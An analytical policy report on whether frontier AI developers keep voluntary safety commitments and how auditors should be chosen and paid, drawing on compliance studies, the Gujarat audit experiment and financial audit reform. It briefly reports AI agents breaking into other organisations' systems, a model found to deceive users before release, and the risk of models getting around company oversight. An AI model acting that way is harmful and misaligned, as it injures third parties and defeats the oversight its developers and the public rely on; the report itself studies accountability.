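| Close rival, secret contract | $100m | 5% | $25m | No |
| Close rival, published contract | $100m | 60% | $300m | Yes |

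If a company has a close rival and the contract is secret, only a fine of more than $1.5 billion would make the wider audit worth buying. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a fine of that size would add $50,000 to the expected loss. Publishing the contract would make the wider audit worth buying without any fine.

Real companies don't know these numbers, and the people who decide may not bear the loss. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's release has less to fear from a scandal in three years. But some directors will keep a promise at a loss because they think it would be wrong to break it. If a promise is vaguely worded, a company can argue that it kept it, and will lose fewer customers than if it had plainly broken it.

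### Who could make a company regret it

Large customers have the most obvious power over AI developers. A bank can refuse to renew a contract, but only if it knows the developer has broken a commitment and can buy a similar model from a more careful one. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. That puts the burden on the possible victims, but it may also lead banks to ask their own AI suppliers harder questions.

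Investors can push a developer toward caution or speed, because a safety scandal and a late release can both lower the value of their shares. Insurers have a simpler interest in avoiding disasters, and the nuclear industry's mutual insurer added to the pressure on badly run plants. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has too short a history for them to judge which developers are careful. An insurer could send its own inspectors, or it could just exclude the worst risks, which would protect only the insurer.

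Employees know far more than any of these outsiders. An engineer who helped choose what the auditor would see can tell a reporter, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers if they resign. But companies can deter employees from speaking up. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group worried about advanced AI, criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Someone who signs such a contract agrees not to criticise the company.

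When a developer breaks a safety commitment, its rivals might expose it, but they may prefer to do the same. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory lowers its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Some developers' policies explicitly tie their safeguards to what competitors do. There is a decent argument for this, since one more dangerous model adds less danger if several are already on sale. But if every developer does it, all of them can end up with lower standards than any would have chosen alone.

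### What the break-ins cost

The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were a real test of these pressures, because few safety failures short of injuring someone are more embarrassing for a developer than an agent breaking into another organisation's systems.

PYMNTS reports that some of the targeted organisations never noticed they had been hacked. In such cases, the developer may be the only party that can find out what happened, because it has the agent's logs.

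The known consequences were mostly political. Calls for regulation grew louder, including from inside the industry, and senators heard evidence about gaps in the hacking laws. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disclosed an inquiry it had already begun. The companies signed a promise to prevent such intrusions. None of this appears to have produced a fine or a court judgment by early December. The valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking after its incident suggests that investors were not leaving.

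Making the penalties as harsh as possible could have backfired. If the public learns of many incidents only because the developer reports them, a developer that expects ruin will be tempted to keep quiet. American environmental regulators have since the 1990s reduced penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations and fix them. This approach also needs inspectors who can catch companies that hide violations, because otherwise companies are still better off not reporting.

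### The 2023 pledges

Researchers have also tested whether AI companies keep their promises in quieter times. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments by 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

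The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, with 13. The companies did well where compliance was easy or good for business. For example, all 16 had described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. They did badly on protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy and run a model. Eleven companies showed no evidence of protecting them, and the average score was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave federal testers access to their models.

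These scores can understate or overstate what a company does. A company might guard its weights carefully but publish nothing about it, since the details could help an attacker. Other points were too easy to get. All 16 companies received one for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

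The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the rest. Membership may help, because the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members were also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write policies and the most attention from journalists.

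### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest index came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside reviewers read material on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators, and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came top with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

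The table sets the index beside the earlier study for the six signatories of the Accord.

| Signatory | 2023 pledges with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
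| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |

OpenAI's 83 per cent and its C don't conflict, because the reviewers judged how safe a company's practices were, not whether it kept its promises, so a company that promised very little and did all of it could still fail. The grades also relied heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models, whose users decide which controls to add.

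Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, so Anthropic's revision was part of a wider retreat. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the documents. Pledges to pause would have been among the hardest to keep in a race, so the compliance condition predicts that they would be among the first to be weakened or dropped.

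### The Seoul pledges

The companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave none of the companies it graded better than a B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All three Chinese signatories were among the other eight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

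Poor detection can't explain this failure. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, so p is close to 1. Writing one also costs little by the industry's standards, so the eight companies must have expected to lose almost nothing by breaking the promise. Publicity alone may not be enough to make a company keep its commitments if its customers and staff don't much care.

Nobody seems to have published a full audit in 2026 of whether the other twelve companies do what their frameworks promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, show why such an audit would be hard. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The comparison is harsh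 for a new field, and they concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. But a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have scored much higher using methods already in the industry.

The wording matters more for compliance than the scores do. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause has kept its promise if two executives briefly discuss one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often can't determine whether a developer has kept such a commitment.

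Developers also change the wording of their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the 306 that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

When companies published their own accounts of revisions, they left out 30 per cent of the substantive changes. They described another 34 per cent only in general terms, so a reader would learn that a group of commitments had changed but not how. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Companies omitted or only vaguely described 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened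 ones.

Zhu did much of the coding with Anthropic's Claude models, and no other person checked it independently. The models' codes also differed from his fairly often on whether an account was specific enough, but much less often on the direction of the changes. He makes no claim about motive, and the people who write these accounts may be keener to discuss new safeguards than old ones. Whatever the motive, an auditor who reads only the current framework will treat each weakened commitment as the original promise.

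### The chemical industry's code

Older industries have a longer record. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people, and Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, became a symbol of an industry the public feared. American chemical makers responded through their trade association, which launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1989. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust. *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private rule-making, describes Responsible Care as partly a statement of "moral obligations", so there is a precedent for Trump's phrase for the Accord.

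The chemical industry association required its members to adopt the Responsible Care code, but for more than a decade it had no outside certification and no penalties for members that performed badly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the reports of toxic releases that American law had required from factories since the late 1980s. The study covered 1,500 companies and allowed for the size of each plant and what it made, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members did reduce their pollution, but more slowly than the industry as a whole.

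The comparison has a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. A company with a poor pollution record has the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and it may also have old plants that are expensive to clean. Members might therefore have improved slowly even if the code helped a little. Even then, membership would be poor evidence that a company takes care. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

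A shared reputation can make the problem worse. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one company's failure often hurts the whole industry. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a scandal costs 100 chemical companies a total of $500 million. If they share the loss equally, the company that caused it loses $5 million, and it will cut corners whenever doing so saves more than that. Nuclear operators had the same problem, but they could see each other's ratings and had the backing of a public regulator, while chemical makers mostly had to trust each other.

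Six AI developers that sign a commitment can watch each other more easily than a hundred chemical makers could, and each would bear a larger share of the damage from a scandal. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on them, because it depended on a law that made every factory report the same measurements, including factories whose owners had never signed the code.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found more encouraging results in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because managers take a promise more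 seriously when they chose to make it. Factories with poor records were less likely to follow through.

That is good evidence that voluntary promises are not always for show. It helps defenders of the Accord less, because the promises worked best under heavy government inspection, and no American agency inspects frontier developers that way. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

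### Pressure from the White House

A government can sometimes change what companies do without passing a law. In April 1962 U.S. Steel raised its prices days after its workers had accepted a modest pay deal that President Kennedy had encouraged. Kennedy had no legal power over steel prices, but he denounced the company on television. The Pentagon began moving orders to cheaper suppliers, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry in which FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to question them. The steel companies withdrew the increase within three days.

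The Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that met the Accord's signatories in December, could in principle do something similar. The Accord gives it no powers, but a company that misses a December deadline will publicly embarrass the White House, and may then worry about federal contracts or how officials will treat it in other disputes. The task force's involvement therefore raises both the chance that a breach is detected and the loss to the company if it is. That is probably enough to get an auditor hired by 31 December. It is less likely to get the auditor a good contract, because the task force may never read it.

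Officials use this kind of pressure for whatever they want, and the task force's job is to keep America ahead. Austin reports that Trump threatened criminal and regulatory action against companies that tried to slow down. In the last row of the invented table, publishing the audit contract made a $100 million audit worthwhile. If the company now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government will punish the three-week delay, at a cost of $3 billion, the expected cost of complying rises to $400 million. That is more than the $300 million it expects to lose by skipping the audit, so it goes back to the narrow audit.

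An agreed pause of six months would be noticed and a delay of three weeks might well not be, but companies have no published rule for where between the two the danger starts. A cautious executive could reasonably decide to avoid any delay, even one needed to fix a problem an auditor has found.

Andrew Ferguson adds to the uncertainty because he chairs the FTC, which is investigating several signatories, and also sits on the task force. Austin suspects the administration may be using the threat of FTC enforcement to make the industry accept its preference for speed. Her article is an opinion piece and does not show that anyone made such a deal. The inquiry also began well before the Accord, so the FTC did not open it to gain leverage over the signing.

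The arrangement is still bad even if Ferguson behaves perfectly. If the FTC drops its case against a signatory, nobody outside will know whether the evidence was weak or the company had been helpful to the task force. If it brings a case, the company can claim it is being punished for something else. Trump also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, which removed the colleagues most likely to object. Ferguson could fix much of this by leaving the task force or handing the investigation to someone who isn't on it.

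Defenders of informal pressure can point to Kennedy and the steel companies, where the pressure came from an elected president, moved faster than Congress and reached conduct that no statute had anticipated. American courts have nonetheless been wary of officials who use threats to get what they could not order. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban a book, but police officers visited the distributors afterwards and the books disappeared from sale. In 1963 the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, partly because the distributors had no hearing or chance to challenge the lists in court.

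That case was about free speech and might not protect a company that wants to delay a model. But the objection to the procedure applies to both, since neither the distributors nor a developer could point to a rule and show that they had complied with it.

Informal pressure from officials is much easier to defend when it holds companies to commitments they have made. The December deadlines, for example, were public, applied to all six signatories, and covered things the companies had already promised to do, so officials who hold companies to them are helping the public get what it was promised. But when officials threaten a company for slowing down, they are deciding how much risk everyone else should run, and no law gave that decision to them or to the companies. Informal pressure can therefore make up for the lack of an enforcer, but the officials applying it may want the opposite of what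 the public was promised.

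## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The White House can press six companies to hire auditors by 31 December, but each company will still decide whom to hire. As CNA reports it, the statement that set the deadline names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also fails to define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Stricter rules would probably bring the firm business, but National Law Review lists most of the same gaps, and the Accord's text confirms her objection.

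An auditor can be a separate company from the developer and still not be independent. In one of Desai's examples, the firm that assesses a developer's safety controls also helped to design them, so it would be criticizing its own work if it reported flaws.

### Six powers over an audit

Someone has to select the auditor, pay the fee, set the audit's scope, grant access to the models and records, decide what to publish, and decide whether to keep the auditor next year. A developer that holds all six powers can shape the result without asking anyone to lie. The company that had its chatbot filters audited but not its agents used only its power over scope. It could have got much the same result by including the agents in the audit but withholding their logs, or by publishing only the favorable findings.

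Taking only one of these powers away from the company may therefore achieve little. If a regulator chose the auditor but the company still set the scope, a better auditor would still examine the same chatbot filters.

The developer should keep some influence over the audit. It has good reason to insist that auditors work on its premises and leave their phones outside, to protect its model weights. It should also see a draft of the report, because auditors make mistakes, but it should not be able to veto publication, because it could then suppress a true finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing them from influencing the conclusions.

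### When it pays to soften a finding

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for nine more years. The auditor finds a serious weakness in how the developer monitors its agents. If the auditor reports the weakness bluntly, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will hire someone else next year, so a blunt report would cost the auditor an expected $4.5 million in profit.

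The auditor could instead call the weakness an "opportunity for improvement". There is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that an accident will expose the softened report and cost the auditor $50 million in lawsuits and lost clients, an expected cost of $2.5 million. Softening the finding still leaves the auditor $2 million better off.

If the developer cannot replace the auditor, the auditor loses nothing by being blunt and has no reason to soften its findings. An auditor that can be replaced should still be blunt if a public laboratory repeats one audit in five and always notices a softened finding, because softening then costs the auditor at least $10 million. But if the auditor also earns $3 million a year advising the same developer, and would lose that work along with the audit, bluntness costs $18 million and softening is again more profitable.

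Many auditors would report the weakness anyway because they are honest, but a developer free to choose its auditor can avoid them. The small number of clients adds to the pressure, since an auditor that specialises in the Accord's six signatories loses a sixth of its market if one of them leaves.

### The factories of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from a study of polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how the factories got their auditors and measured the effects on audit reports and pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

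From 1996, a court order required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports.

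The safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited the factories unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter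 got 35,000 rupees for each audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Auditors at these factories reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne dust and soot were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

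In Gujarat, new rules that changed who hired and paid auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them, although some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others, a modest but real difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers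 cap the highest readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which rule had the largest effect, although honesty did improve abruptly when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on each other. For example, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to take the samples without a proper fee, and if nobody rechecked their work, they could keep the fee instead of spending it on sampling.

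A central fund would be easy to copy for AI, since even a very thorough audit costs little compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Random assignment is possible if there are at least a few competent auditors. Gujarat's existing three-year limit suggests that rotation alone is not enough, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could lose one factory and expect work from another.

Gujarat's rechecks would be harder to use for AI audits. Two competent teams trying to make a model help with a cyberattack may get very different results because one is more inventive, whereas competent chemists testing the same chimney should get similar numbers. If an AI auditor's pay depended on agreeing with the recheck, as it did in Gujarat, an auditor who found a flaw that the second team missed would lose money. A public laboratory could still recheck questions that have a right answer, such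 as whether the auditor read the agents' logs, or hide a known flaw and see whether the auditor finds it.

The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to clean up only if the penalties for a bad report would cost more than the cleaning. Under the Accord, by contrast, a bad report goes to a committee of the developer's board.

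### Rating agencies and Enron

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. By then the United States had reformed its credit-rating agencies and company auditors after major scandals.

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling a bundle of mortgages could approach several agencies and pay whichever offered the best rating. The commission that Congress created to investigate the crisis reported that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

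The agencies had also badly misjudged how far house prices could fall, so the bank's fee doesn't explain all of this. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite better isolates the effect of who pays. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

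In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a public board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new complex security. This would have stopped issuers from shopping for ratings in that market, much as the Gujarat experiment stopped plants from choosing their auditors. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. These fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole would have been foolish to risk its reputation for them. But the partner in charge of the account depended on Enron for his position, and the threat of ruin to a firm does not always deter the people who could cause it. Andersen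 lost almost all its clients in 2002.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor of a listed company. The auditor cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

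The company still chooses and pays its auditor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected. That figure exaggerates the problem, because inspectors often pick audits that look risky and the accounts may be right even when the auditor lacked evidence. But nobody would have known about these failures without the board's inspections.

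The Accord's board committees could choose the auditors, as audit committees do for company accounts. But the shareholders who lose money when accounts are false elect the directors, while the people most at risk from a dangerous model have no vote in board elections.

### Who tests frontier models now

Most outside assessments of frontier models rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer gives an outsider more access, it usually does so under a special contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is the best that anyone achieves today, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious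 deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

The nonprofit METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Even without a fee, the developer still controls access. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and ask how OpenAI had trained it. METR disclosed in its report that, in return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. It added that its other published reports had not required such approval.

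In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their users, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice in its report on the model, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the warning, but readers learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

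Government testers don't depend on developers for money. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which tests many of the leading models before release. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify any model as safe. Developers give it access voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its findings could give it less time or less access to the next model.

CAISI, the American government's testing office, is in a similar position. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the government evaluate new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but that it is not independent of industry influence. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact"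 in government. It also concentrates on national security, so it may not look at other harms.

Officials have not been very open about this work either. The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, as Trump had ordered. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that three days later the administration was preparing to brief companies on the framework but would not comment on whether the public would ever see it. People have little reason to trust a publicly funded test that they cannot read.

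In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a training run go wrong and hear the argument over whether to release a model, neither of which may appear in the files an annual auditor receives. Hiding the agents from an embedded evaluator would also be much harder.

Embedding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners permanently in the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, which found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks, even though they were public employees whom the banks could not dismiss. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day, and whom the developer can remove, would need at least as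 much protection. They should have a fixed term, an outside employer and the ability to take a serious warning to someone outside the company.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Apart from the audit requirement, it resembles the laws of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers above the revenue and computing-power thresholds in California's SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (2026).

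The table compares the new rules in the Gujarat experiment with the text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Accord assigns none of these powers, so they all stay with the company.

| Power | Gujarat experiment | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Select the auditor | Researchers, by lot | The developer |
| Pay | A central fund, at a rate fixed in advance | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
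| Set the scope | The state's audit rules | The act, which covers compliance with its rules and an assessment of internal controls |
| Grant access | The audit scheme required factory visits and samples | The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, under its own security rules |
| Publish | The auditor reported to the regulator | The developer, within 30 days, with redactions |
| Keep or replace | A new draw each year | The developer, each year |

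The act deals best with scope. A developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, so an audit of the chatbot filters alone would not satisfy the law. But the developer still decides in its framework how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply, and the auditor does not have to say whether that threshold is sensible.

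The act's rules on conflicts of interest are less extensive than those for audits of company accounts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest held by the people who worked on it. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from also selling consulting to the developer, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report.

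The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can. Oddly, the attorney general, who enforces the law, is also entitled only to a redacted copy. Another clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds out of public records, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. It would have been simpler to give officials the full text and require them to keep it secret.

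According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums matter little to a frontier developer. The published report probably matters more, because customers and journalists can see what the auditor examined and what the company blacked out.

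### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates auditors rather than developers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or carry out an AI audit covered by the law without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

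Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial, business or job connection would reasonably be expected to compromise their independence. They may not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job. Without that wait, an auditor can write a lenient report and start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends. A ban on payment by results doesn't prevent this kind of reward, because the company never has to mention it.

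To register, an auditor must give the state information about itself and pay a fee. Registration helps buyers compare auditors and helps the state find dishonest ones, but it does not by itself show which auditors are competent. The voluntary licence in California's SB 813 may eventually do more to show that.

### Ways of choosing

There are at least six ways to choose an auditor, and each gives somebody an opportunity to influence the result.

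| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Quick, and the company can judge technical skill | It can shop for leniency |
| A board committee | Some distance from the managers who want a release | Directors still answer for the company's interests |
| A regulator | Answers to the public, at least indirectly | Officials may want speed, or may favour some companies |
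| Lot | Leniency wins an auditor no extra work | Needs several auditors who are all good enough |
| An insurer | Loses money if the auditor misses a danger | Cares only about losses it has insured |
| The company, from an accredited list | Keeps out the incompetent | Shopping continues within the list |

Insurers have run safety inspections well in the past. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. But an insurer that excludes the worst risks from its policies has no reason to inspect for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurance covers, and to require developers that sell to public agencies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

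The value of an accredited list of auditors depends on who keeps it. SAFA's plan to set auditors' qualifications would leave the list to a body that the audited companies founded. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit modelled on the accounting oversight board. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that prevent auditor shopping, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, so they have some interest in the growth of auditing. But their proposals would also burden auditors, which makes it less likely that they are mainly an advertisement.

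Desai's own remedies are milder. She asks for minimum qualifications, clear methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. An established firm could meet all of these while the developer still chose and paid it. Gujarat required auditors to be qualified and could strike them off, but its auditors still reported false figures. Of her proposals, independent review is closest to what worked there, provided that the reviewer repeats part of the audit and doesn't just read the paperwork.

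The evidence favours choosing auditors by lot from a list that a public body keeps, paying them from a common fund, and rechecking a sample of their work. The developer could object to an auditor if it showed a real conflict, such as a contract with a rival, but could not reject one for being strict. Because selection would be random, a regulator could not send a friendly auditor to a favoured company, which is a serious concern when officials want the industry to move fast.

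### Too few auditors

The usual argument against strict independence rules is that hardly anyone is qualified to audit AI developers. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". An auditor has to understand how models behave and how attackers misuse them, and be able to examine a company's records and controls. People who understand the models have often worked for a developer, while most people with auditing experience gained it in accounting or computer security. A strict ban on developers' former employees would therefore remove some of the best candidates.

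Desai sees a need to combine technical testers with people trained in auditing, as do Brundage and colleagues, and partnerships could help. Desai describes an early example in which the American accountants' professional body has joined a company called AIUC to offer a standard examination of a firm's security controls together with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. An ordinary business's agents are much easier to assess than an unreleased frontier model, but the people doing this work will learn skills needed for frontier audits.

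The shortage may also make governments a better choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. The point about numbers seems right, since five clients can't support many competing firms. But the commentary also notes that under the proposal CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could then wait out an understaffed public tester. Independence from the White House would matter as much as staff, because an administration that wants speed could keep the office small.

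A shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay a full lottery, which needs enough of them to make the draw worthwhile. But it doesn't justify leaving the developer with its other powers, such as control over the auditor's pay and access. Even when auditors are scarce, their contracts can pay them from a common fund and let them read the agents' logs.

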